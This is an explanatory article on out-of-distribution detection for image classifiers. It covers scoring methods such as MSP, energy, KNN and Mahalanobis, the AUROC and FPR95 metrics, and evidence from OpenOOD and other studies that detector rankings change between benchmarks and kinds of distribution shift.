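# Why Out-of-Distribution Detectors That Rank Well on One Benchmark Fail on Others

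## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Most research on OOD detection concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. An ordinary classifier's list has no "none of these" option, so a network with ten animal classes will label a photograph of a car as some animal, possibly with high confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 91% on random noise.

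Such an answer can do harm in practice. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a diagnostic network shown a disease absent from its training data, a case that should be referred to a human expert. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) mentions foreign material on a food-sorting line that might trigger an allergy. An OOD detector triggers the referral or stops the line.

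Researchers also use OOD detection to test uncertainty estimates. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, define it as uncertainty that should be high for an input unlike anything in the training set and should fall once that input is added to the set. Nobody knows the correct epistemic uncertainty for a given photograph, so researchers instead check whether the estimate is higher on data from another source, as it should be. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package and benchmark study, describe OOD detection as a standard task for evaluating uncertainty and a common proxy for the quality of epistemic estimates.

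This test was especially important for "deterministic" methods. The strongest uncertainty estimates had come from deep ensembles, which average the outputs of several separate networks and so multiply the computation needed for training and for each prediction. A deterministic method needs only one network with fixed weights and one forward pass (a single run of the input through the network). Many such methods use distance or density in the network's internal representation to judge how unfamiliar an input is. Mukhoti and colleagues reported that their single network distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers with an AUROC (a measure defined below) of 97.86%, compared with 97.73% for an ensemble of five networks.

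It is less clear how much that proves about uncertainty in general. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) objected in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that earlier work had evaluated deterministic methods only on OOD detection. They found many of the methods poorly calibrated under distribution shift, meaning that the uncertainty was a bad guide to the network's actual errors. Hofman and colleagues also found that results varied with the test. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, a plain single network was highly competitive at abstaining on likely mistakes, but a deep ensemble clearly beat it at detecting images that bore little resemblance to the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that an AUROC on OOD data depends on both the quality of the uncertainty measure and the particular kind of shift in the test.

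### From one image to a decision

Take a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, and give it a house number from SVHN (Street View House Numbers). The network's successive layers transform the pixels until the layer before last outputs a vector of numbers, the features, written $h$ here. In ResNet-18, a network common in CIFAR experiments, $h$ has 512 entries. The last layer is a linear map from features to logits, one raw score per class:

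$$z = Wh + b$$

Row $k$ of the matrix $W$ holds the weights for class $k$, so the logit $z_k$ is large when the features line up with those weights. Ten logits come out for the house number, none of them for "house number". Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The division makes the ten values sum to one whatever the picture shows.

A post-hoc detector computes a single number, the score $S(x)$, from the features, logits or probabilities of an already trained network. In all the formulas below, a higher score means more like ID data; some of the original papers use the opposite sign. The system accepts the input as ID if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and flags it otherwise. Since nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, practitioners usually choose the threshold $\lambda$ from ID data alone, for instance so that the system accepts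 95% of ID inputs.

### The basic scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

Softmax confidence is a poor estimate of the probability that a classifier's prediction is correct. But OOD inputs tend to get lower confidence than correctly classified ID inputs, and a detector needs only that difference to separate them.

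MSP runs into trouble when a classifier has many similar classes. A perfectly familiar photograph of one dog breed may spread its probability over several other breeds and end up with a low maximum. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore skipped the softmax and took the maximum logit:

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_k z_k$$

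The mean AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8% when the in-distribution data was Places365, a large collection of scene photographs. It rose by 0.14 points on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap little.

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is a constant, often 1. At that value the energy score is a smoothed maximum, above the largest logit by at most $\log K$ for $K$ classes. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows how the three scores fit together at $T=1$:

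$$\log S_{\text{MSP}} = S_{\text{MaxLogit}} - S_{\text{energy}}$$

Liu and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two real images. A CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number had nearly the same MSP score, with softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99. Their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11, so by the identity above, their largest logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1. Both logit scores differ by about four points between the images, and subtracting one score from the other cancels that difference in MSP.

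Two further scores work on the features directly. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the features of every training image, scaled to length one, and measure how far the new input lies from its $k$-th nearest neighbour among them:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert \bar h - \bar h_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad \bar h = h / \lVert h \rVert_2$$

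Here $\bar h_{(k)}$ is that neighbour's scaled feature vector. They used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10. The scaling removes the feature vector's length, so only its direction affects the score.

The Mahalanobis score replaces the stored training points with a summary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how training features scatter around their class means:

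$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction. Suppose ID features have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and the two are uncorrelated. A displacement of 5 from the class mean adds $(5/10)^2 = 0.25$ to the squared distance on the first axis and $5^2 = 25$ on the second. A small displacement therefore adds much more to the distance in directions where the training data hardly vary.

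The score corresponds to a model in which the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, with the same shape for every class. Sun and colleagues tested whether class features are normally distributed and rejected that hypothesis, though a score can still separate data usefully when its model is wrong. Papers use the score's name for different versions of the method. Lee and colleagues' full method also perturbs the input and combines several layers, which raised AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 93.92% to 99.14%. Tajwar and colleagues and some other later work use only the second-to-last layer, and other variants change the means or the covariance.

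Activation-shaping methods edit the features and then compute a logit score, usually energy. *ReAct* (2021) caps features at a ceiling estimated from ID data. ASH, from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), removes most of an input's features and adjusts the rest. SCALE, from *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), multiplies all of an input's features by one factor computed from that input. Xu and colleagues used assumptions about how ID and OOD activations differ to derive that scaling helps detection and removing features hurts it. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the condition behind that derivation fails in three of the four main setups of OpenOOD, a benchmark suite described below. In those three, removing features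 separated ID from OOD data better than scaling did over a broad range of settings.

### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a bad measure of a detector. If 99 inputs in 100 are familiar, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. Researchers mostly report two other numbers.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As the threshold moves from strict to lenient, the curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted. Its area has a simpler reading, as the probability that a random ID input outscores a random OOD input:

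$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{ID}}) > S(x_{\text{OOD}})\big)$$

AUROC counts a tie between an ID score and an OOD score as one half. Chance gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

An invented case with 20 ID images and 5 OOD images shows the arithmetic.

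| Detector | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 30, and eighteen between 60 and 95 | 10, 35, 40, 45, 50 | 92% | 80% |
| B | sixteen between 60 and 89, four between 91 and 95 | 10, 15, 20, 25, 90 | 84% | 20% |

Pairing each of the 20 ID images with each of the 5 OOD images gives 100 pairs. Under detector A, the OOD image at 10 scores below all 20 ID images and each of the other four scores below 18 of them, so 20 + 72 = 92 pairs are correctly ordered. For FPR95, 19 of the 20 ID images must pass, so the threshold drops to 30, and four of the five OOD images also pass. Under detector B, four OOD images score below all 20 ID images and the one at 90 scores below only four of them, so 80 + 4 = 84 pairs are correctly ordered. The threshold that admits 19 ID images is now at least 60, and only one OOD image passes.

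So A has the better AUROC and B has the better FPR95. Two ID images with unusually low scores are enough to give A a poor FPR95, because they lower the threshold below most of the OOD scores. They affect A's AUROC much less, because they make A misrank only eight in a hundred pairs of ID and OOD images.

Real detectors also change rank depending on the metric. In Liu and colleagues' results for a CIFAR-10 network tested on SVHN, MSP had a better AUROC than energy (91.89% against 90.96%), but energy had a much better FPR95 (35.59% against 48.49%). FPR95 is more useful to someone who will run the system at a threshold that passes 95% of normal traffic, while AUROC is more useful to someone who hasn't chosen a threshold yet.

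FPR95 also depends on which inputs are labelled positive, while AUROC does not. The definition above counts ID inputs as positive. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) counts OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the invented case, catching at least 95% of five OOD images means catching all five. Detector A then flags 2 of 20 ID images, or 10%, and detector B flags 16, or 80%, so the order of the two detectors reverses again.

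### How a benchmark produces a ranking

To build a benchmark, researchers choose one ID dataset, a classifier for it, and several OOD datasets whose classes the classifier was not trained to recognize. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark of the widely used OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues keep 9,000 test photographs as ID data. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show individual objects, are the near-OOD sets, meaning those that closely resemble the ID data. The far-OOD sets are MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Textures and Places365.

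Images of in-distribution classes, such as trucks, must first be removed from the OOD datasets, because a detector that correctly accepted one would be marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 such images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. They also set aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images, from 20 categories absent from the test data, for tuning the detectors' settings. They then computed each detector's AUROC on every OOD dataset, averaged the scores within the near and far groups and over three training runs of the network, and ranked the methods by these averages.

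Two detectors with nearly the same average error can perform very differently on individual datasets. Sun and colleagues compared energy and Mahalanobis scores on one CIFAR-10 network and five OOD datasets. The average FPR95 was 38.02% for energy and 37.94% for Mahalanobis. On SVHN, however, energy wrongly accepted 54.41% of the images and Mahalanobis 9.24%, while on Places365 energy wrongly accepted 42.77% and Mahalanobis 83.50%. The detectors also differed in average AUROC, which was 93.05% for energy and 86.50% for Mahalanobis.

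Readers usually take a ranking to mean that the top method is the better detector and will stay near the top on unfamiliar, untested data. Tajwar and colleagues observe that papers have claimed the state of the art by beating earlier methods on a selected set of ID and OOD datasets. The inference from such results to general performance would be sound if the OOD datasets were a fair sample of what a deployed system will meet, but they are a handful of public collections with suitable labels, and there is no agreed population of "everything else" to sample from. Readers also tacitly expect the ranking to hold for other networks, although Krumpl and colleagues note that most evaluations use networks from basic training recipes. Zhang and colleagues ran about 40 methods under one protocol and found none that consistently outperformed the others across their benchmarks.

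## How much detector rankings change between benchmarks

The papers that introduced the early detectors each used their own selection of test datasets. In 2021, Tajwar and colleagues tested three of the best-known methods, MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis, on the same 16 ID-OOD dataset pairs. ODIN is a variant of MSP that divides the logits by a large temperature before the softmax and, in its full form, also shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence.

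CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN each served as the ID data. The OOD data came from those three and four other collections: CelebA (celebrity faces), STL-10 (everyday objects), LSUN (scene photographs) and Tiny ImageNet. The researchers left out pairs with many classes in common, such as CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which share nine. All three detectors used the same ResNet-34 networks, and each result is an average over three runs. In the main experiment, the researchers did not tune the detectors on OOD data, so ODIN kept its temperature at 1,000 and did not alter the input pixels.

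Mahalanobis had a better AUROC than ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs. When Tajwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training images, it was ahead on only 3. Their AUROCs (%) with CIFAR-100 as the ID data show how uneven the change was:

| OOD data | ODIN, all training data | Mahalanobis, all training data | ODIN, one tenth | Mahalanobis, one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
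| STL-10 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 83.1 | 83.7 | 66.8 | 52.0 |
| LSUN | 84.7 | 86.9 | 68.4 | 50.9 |
| SVHN | 81.2 | 88.1 | 52.8 | 82.3 |

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the reversal to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. For 512 features the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, while a tenth of CIFAR-100 is only 5,000 images. Results from their own detector support this explanation. It uses the plain average squared distance to 20 stored images per class, so it needs no covariance matrix. It beat Mahalanobis on 4 pairs with all the training data and on 10 pairs with a tenth of it.

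A poor covariance estimate can't be the whole explanation, though. With the smaller training set, Mahalanobis lost 36 points on LSUN but only 6 on SVHN, using the same matrix for both. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell from 79% to 37%, so its features were different.

Win counts also don't show the size of each win. With a tenth of the data, ODIN beat Mahalanobis on 13 of the 16 pairs, but their average AUROCs across all 16 were almost equal, at 77.8% for ODIN and 77.6% for Mahalanobis. Two of Mahalanobis's three wins came with SVHN as the OOD data, by 34 and 30 points. Someone using these results to choose between the two would need to know whether their system is likely to encounter data like SVHN.

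### Two toy datasets

Tajwar and colleagues also made two small datasets of points in a plane to show that such reversals don't come from implementation details. On each dataset, they compared MSP on top of a linear classifier with a distance score, the negative distance from a test point to the nearest training point. Both approaches classified the ID test points perfectly.

In the first dataset, one ID class clusters around the point (−10, −10), the other around (−2, −2), and the OOD points around (6.5, 6.5). The clusters are tight, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. The boundary between the two classes runs roughly halfway between them, near (−6, −6). With only two classes, MSP depends on nothing but the gap between the two logits:

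$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|z_1-z_2|}}$$

For a linear classifier, this gap is proportional to the distance from the boundary. The ID cluster centres are about 5.7 units from the boundary, and the OOD cluster centre is about 17.7 units from it, on the same side as the second class. The classifier is therefore more confident about every OOD point than about any ID point, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%. The distance score has an AUROC of 100%, because the OOD cluster is about 12 units from the closest ID cluster, while an ID test point usually has a training point within a fraction of a unit.

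In the second dataset, one ID class has nine points in a ring of radius 2.5 around (−5, −5) and six outliers close together near (−0.8, −0.8). The other ID class is a ring of 15 points around (8, 8). Ten OOD points are scattered around (0, 0). A boundary halfway between the classes would pass near (2.7, 2.7), closer to the OOD points than to any ID point. The OOD points therefore get the lowest confidence, and MSP reaches 100%.

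The distance score falls to 32.5% on the same data. The centre of the OOD points is only 1.1 units from the six outliers. Neighbouring points are 1.0 units apart on one ring and 1.7 on the other, and a random half of the ID points are test points. So an ordinary ring point is often farther from its nearest training point than an OOD point is from an outlier. With 30 ID points and 10 OOD points, the exact figure means little, but the mechanism would work the same way in a larger dataset.

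Whether a distance score works on data of this kind depends on how it combines the distances. When Tajwar and colleagues averaged the squared distances to each class's training points and took the smaller average, the AUROC on the second dataset rose to 100%, because a few outliers have little effect on an average. When they averaged over both classes, the AUROC fell to 0%, because the OOD points lie between the classes, while each ID point is far from the other class.

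The choice of average also mattered on real images. For a network trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, the version that averages over all classes had an AUROC of 44.1% on SVHN and 82.7% on LSUN. The version that takes the closest class had an AUROC of 76.2% on SVHN and 77.4% on LSUN.

### OpenOOD

Toy datasets can prove that reversals are possible but not that they are common. A trained network's features might avoid both problems. To find out how often rankings change in practice, researchers need to test many detectors under one protocol, and for years no such protocol existed. Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers from major conferences and found that the choice of datasets was inconsistent. In some papers, researchers had also tuned their methods on the OOD data they later used for testing.

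The first version of OpenOOD, from 2022, began to unify the evaluation, mostly on small datasets. One flaw was that the example outliers used to train some methods shared classes with the test data. Version 1.5 separated the data for training, tuning and testing, and added experiments on ImageNet. All post-hoc detectors use the same networks: a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs for CIFAR and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet), and a publicly available ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K (the full 1,000 classes).

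Zhang and colleagues also excluded the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet that many earlier papers had used, because resizing left visible artefacts that make detection trivial. Six of the 16 pairs in the study by Tajwar and colleagues contain those images. The reversal still appears in the other ten pairs, where Mahalanobis beats ODIN on six with all the training data but on only two with a tenth of it.

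The table gives average AUROCs (%) from Zhang and colleagues for some of the detectors they tested. The Mahalanobis ensemble is the version that combines several layers.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 80.91 | 79.77 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
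| KNN | 90.64 | 92.96 | 80.18 | 82.40 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.20 | 80.58 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 58.69 | 69.39 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Mahalanobis ensemble | 60.43 | 73.90 | 46.31 | 66.00 | 49.67 | 67.52 |

KNN and ASH nearly trade ranks between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, KNN ranks first among 20 post-hoc detectors and ASH ranks sixteenth. On near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, ASH ranks first among 19 and KNN ranks fifteenth.

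That comparison changes the ID data, the OOD data and the network at once. The ImageNet-200 results come from a ResNet-18, as the CIFAR results do, and ASH ranks sixth there on near-OOD data, so the change of network cannot explain its whole climb from sixteenth. But architecture also matters. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50, both got much worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer.

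Rankings also change when only the OOD data changes. On the same ImageNet-200 networks, MSP ranks second of 20 detectors on near-OOD data and eleventh on far-OOD data.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that inconsistent evaluation in earlier work is partly why no detector is clearly best. That inconsistency may explain why researchers built detectors that suit different data. But rankings also reverse in their own table, which uses a single protocol, so standardising the test does not remove the reversals.

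The rank of a newer method also changes between benchmarks. In *RankOOD*, Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025) trained networks to keep logits in a fixed order for each predicted class, and flagged inputs whose logits departed from that order. The order covered all ten classes for CIFAR-10, but only the ten highest and ten lowest positions for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. They compared this method with 34 others on OpenOOD data. By AUROC, it ranked first on near-OOD data for ImageNet-200, sixth on far-OOD data for the same networks, and tenth on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100. But eight of the nine methods ahead of it there led by less than a point.

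The ninth, outlier exposure, led by almost eight points. It trains the network to give low confidence to a separate collection of outlier images. Zhang and colleagues point out that the outlier images they used resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. On the far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, which look quite different, outlier exposure had a lower AUROC than KNN, which uses no outliers.

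### Harder data, changed order and scores below chance

Some OOD data are harder than others to tell from ID data, so AUROC can drop from one dataset to another without changing how detectors rank, as long as every detector drops by a similar amount. On ImageNet-1K, all 19 post-hoc detectors do worse on near-OOD data than on far-OOD data, partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by how well detectors did on them.

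For CIFAR, the benchmark groups OOD images by content instead, and which group is harder depends on the detector. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, MSP and energy do better on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones (80.27% versus 77.76% for MSP). KNN and Mahalanobis do better on far-OOD images, Mahalanobis by more than ten points.

Other measures of how far a dataset lies from the training data also conflict. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used OpenOOD data to measure how sharply a network's loss curves as its weights change. For CIFAR-100 networks, the curvature in the steepest direction was 2.2 times the ID value on near-OOD data and 7.4 times on far-OOD data. But the total curvature over all directions hardly differed between the two, at about 2.4 times the ID value on near-OOD data and 2.5 times on far-OOD data.

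A change in ranking is stronger evidence than a drop in scores, because a difficulty common to all detectors can lower their scores but can't reorder them. How much the change matters depends on the gaps between detectors. MSP and KNN differ by 0.09 points on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, which is less than the variation between training runs, so their order there is not meaningful. ASH trails KNN by 15 points on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10 but leads it by 7 on ImageNet-1K, which is a real reversal. The rankings are not random, though. Zhang and colleagues found that detectors with higher near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K also tend to have higher far-OOD AUROC. No detector is consistently best across the benchmarks, but some are consistently poor, such as the Mahalanobis ensemble, which is last in every column of the table above.

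Neither of these explains an AUROC below 50%. As OOD data become more like ID data, the two sets of scores overlap more and the AUROC approaches 50%. It falls below that only if the detector tends to rate OOD inputs as more familiar than ID inputs, as MSP did in the first toy dataset. The Mahalanobis ensemble averages 46.31% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, so it does worse than chance on at least one of the two datasets in that group. On far-OOD data for the same networks, it averages 66.00%.

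On ImageNet-200, RankFeat, a detector that removes the strongest component of the network's feature matrix, does worse on far-OOD data (38.22% on average) than on near-OOD data (56.92%).

A detector with an AUROC below chance can still be informative, since reversing the sign of its score turns an AUROC of $A$ into $100\% - A$. In the first toy dataset, this would make MSP perfect. For RankFeat, it would raise the far-OOD average to 61.78% but lower the near-OOD average to 43.08%. Whoever deploys RankFeat has to choose the sign before knowing which OOD inputs will arrive, and either choice leaves the average for one group below chance.

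The Mahalanobis ensemble's average of 73.90% on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10 is also far below the 99.14% that Lee and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The networks and test data differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but part of the gap may come from tuning. The original method uses OOD examples to set each layer's weight, whereas OpenOOD keeps the test classes out of the tuning data.

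### Different uncertainty tasks favour different estimators

The rankings of uncertainty estimators vary similarly, between tasks as well as between datasets. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented 19 methods and evaluated them on 13 tasks. For OOD detection, they mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with corrupted ones, such as blurred or noisy versions. They used the second of five severity levels, which was enough to lower the classifier's accuracy by 27%. The corrupted images still show familiar classes, so the task tests whether methods detect changed appearance, not new objects.

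Mahalanobis was the best method on this task but the weakest at abstention, in which a system declines to answer on its most uncertain inputs and is scored on its accuracy on the rest. Its scores were also unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, while nearly all the other methods had rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 with that disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues consider the lack of correlation a strength, because an estimator of epistemic uncertainty should ignore ambiguity in the image. They suggest pairing Mahalanobis with a second estimator that handles the ambiguity.

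Mahalanobis won at OOD detection, but it was the only method whose settings the researchers had fitted to corruptions of exactly that severity, and its advantage had already vanished at the third level. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, models feature density in a similar way but had no such fitting, and it came last with an AUROC of 67.5%. The comparison is at least as much evidence for the value of knowing the shift in advance as for the merits of Mahalanobis distance.

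Small differences between tasks changed how the methods ranked. Two "evidential" methods, which train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities, were clearly the best at predicting whether an answer was correct. They lost that lead at abstention because their classifiers were less accurate. Mucsányi and colleagues then repeated all the experiments on CIFAR-10. On nine of the 13 tasks, the CIFAR-10 ranking had a correlation of 0.5 or less with the ImageNet ranking.

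All these comparisons mix the effect of the score with the effect of the model behind it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, held the model fixed and compared two ways of representing uncertainty. An ensemble, or a network with random weights, gives several probability vectors for a single input. A distribution-based approach treats these vectors as equally likely samples and measures how much they vary. A set-based approach records the lowest and highest probability given to each class and considers every distribution within those limits. Wang and colleagues computed three uncertainty measures for each approach from the same predictions, using six types of model, each trained ten times.

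Neither approach was consistently better. Among the set-based measures, the generalised Hartley measure, which is based on how much probability the set leaves undecided between classes, had the highest average AUROC in all four main OOD tests. The entropy difference, which subtracts the lowest entropy in the set from the highest, was often the worst. The top rank was therefore stable, but only six measures were compared. The Hartley measure also requires a calculation over every subset of the classes, which means 1,024 subsets for ten classes and too many to compute for ImageNet's thousand classes.

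Two of the four OOD tests used ships, an applied case with more realistic images than CIFAR. The models learned to classify vessels from the SeaShip dataset and were then tested on detecting either corrupted versions of those images or ships from other collections. The entropy difference ranked last of the six measures on both tests, with AUROCs of 79.29% on the corrupted images and 85.16% on the other ships. But it ranked second when CIFAR-10 was the ID data and pictures of clothing were the OOD data, with an AUROC of 87.44%, less than a point behind the best measure.

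Wang and colleagues also tested abstention on microscope images of tissue from five Dutch medical centres. The models trained on images from three centres that use one make of scanner, and the test included images from two centres with other makes. Here the ranking barely changed between familiar and unfamiliar scanners. The entropy difference was last on both, and the distribution-based Wasserstein measure was first or tied for first. However, the gaps were tiny, with the best and worst measures differing by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1 on the unfamiliar scanners.

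## The kinds of shift that benchmarks contain

A blurred photograph of a dog and a clear photograph of a car both differ from the training data of an animal classifier, but only the car lies outside its list of classes. Researchers call the appearance of new classes semantic shift, and a change in how known classes look covariate shift. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, a benchmark for models that take both images and text, define semantic shift by the labels alone. The classes in the training data and the classes in the test data have no member in common:

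$$\mathcal{Y}_{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{Y}_{\text{test}} = \varnothing$$

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs $x$ changes, but the relation between an input and its correct label $y$ stays the same:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

These two conditions can overlap. New classes bring new images, so $P(x)$ almost always changes under semantic shift as well. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes semantic shift as new classes with $P(x)$ roughly unchanged, but few test sets come close to that ideal case. In practice, the two kinds differ in whether the correct label is one the classifier can output.

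Whether a shift is covariate or semantic depends on the task as well as the image. Anthony and colleagues count ink marks in photographs of skin as covariate shift, because the classifier separates malignant lesions from benign ones and ink doesn't change which kind a lesion is. They count ink in photographs of metal nuts as semantic shift, because that classifier sorts nuts by type of defect and its training data included no ink defects.

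Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and proposed one. Roughly, a dataset is OOD if nearly all of it falls in a region of inputs and labels where ID data almost never occur. Taken literally, this definition would include dog photographs blurrier than any in the training source, but Zhang and colleagues treat such photographs as ID because "dog" is one of the training classes.

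### Near and far

The terms near-OOD and far-OOD are looser. *Vision Also You Need* (2026), on detection with a multimodal language model, bases them on meaning, so wolves are near-OOD for a classifier trained to recognise dogs, and classes with distant meanings are far-OOD. According to *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detector built from an ensemble of classifiers, far-OOD datasets also contain a large covariate shift, which makes them easier to detect. Other researchers use "near" to mean "hard to detect". Most of these uses assume that detection gets easier as the data become less like the training data, though Anthony and colleagues report a counterexample involving the colour of artefacts.

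Near and far groups can therefore differ both in how distant the new classes are in meaning and in how much the images' appearance has changed. CIFAR-100 has different classes from CIFAR-10, but their images look very similar because both datasets come from a larger collection, Tiny Images. SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in both classes and appearance. CIFAR-10-C changes only the appearance, by adding noise, blur and other corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. A detector that reacted to appearance alone could do very well on SVHN, do little better than chance on CIFAR-100, and flag many CIFAR-10-C images that the classifier might still get right.

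The table gives the contents of the common test sets and how Zhang and colleagues group them.

| ID data | Test set | Contents | New classes? | Source and appearance | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Objects and animals | Yes | Same parent collection | Near |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Objects and animals | Yes | Another collection, similar subjects | Near |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, MNIST | House numbers, handwritten digits | Yes | Very different | Far |
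| CIFAR-10 | Textures, Places365 | Surface patterns, scenes | Yes | Very different, often no central object | Far |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | No | Changed on purpose | None |
| ImageNet | SSB-Hard | 49,000 images in 980 categories | Yes | Same parent collection, ImageNet-21K | Near |
| ImageNet | NINCO | 5,879 images chosen by hand | Yes | Other collections | Near |
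| ImageNet | iNaturalist | Plants | Yes | Nature photographs | Far |
| ImageNet | Textures | Surface patterns | Yes | Very different | Far |
| ImageNet | OpenImage-O | Varied objects and scenes | Yes | Another general collection | Far |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-C, -R, -V2 | Known classes with corruptions, in other styles, or photographed anew | No | Changed to varying degrees | Accepted in full-spectrum tests |

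A test set labelled "far" can still resemble the training data. OpenImage-O is a general photograph collection, like ImageNet, but it is in the far group because detectors do well on it. Zhang and colleagues grouped ImageNet's test sets by detector performance because ImageNet's thousand classes were too varied for them to find a clear way to group the sets by meaning.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, energy does slightly worse on the far sets than on the near ones. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports mean energy scores that fit this result. ID images averaged 11.14, and a higher score marks an image as more like the ID data. Textures, a far set of surface images, averaged 7.80, slightly higher than the near sets CIFAR-10 (7.74) and Tiny ImageNet (7.35), which include animals and vehicles.

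The cleanest way to isolate a change of class is to split a single dataset, for example by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and using the other four as OOD data. Studies of open-set recognition, which has essentially the same goal as OOD detection, often do this. Zhang and colleagues object that such splits leave too few classes to represent real conditions, and they prefer pairs of datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

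### Full-spectrum evaluation

Standard tests don't check whether a detector accepts covariate-shifted images of known classes, such as a blurred photo of a dog. Full-spectrum evaluation adds these images to the ID data and leaves the OOD data unchanged. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues add 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which has 15 types of corruption at five severities, along with all of ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) and ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected test set).

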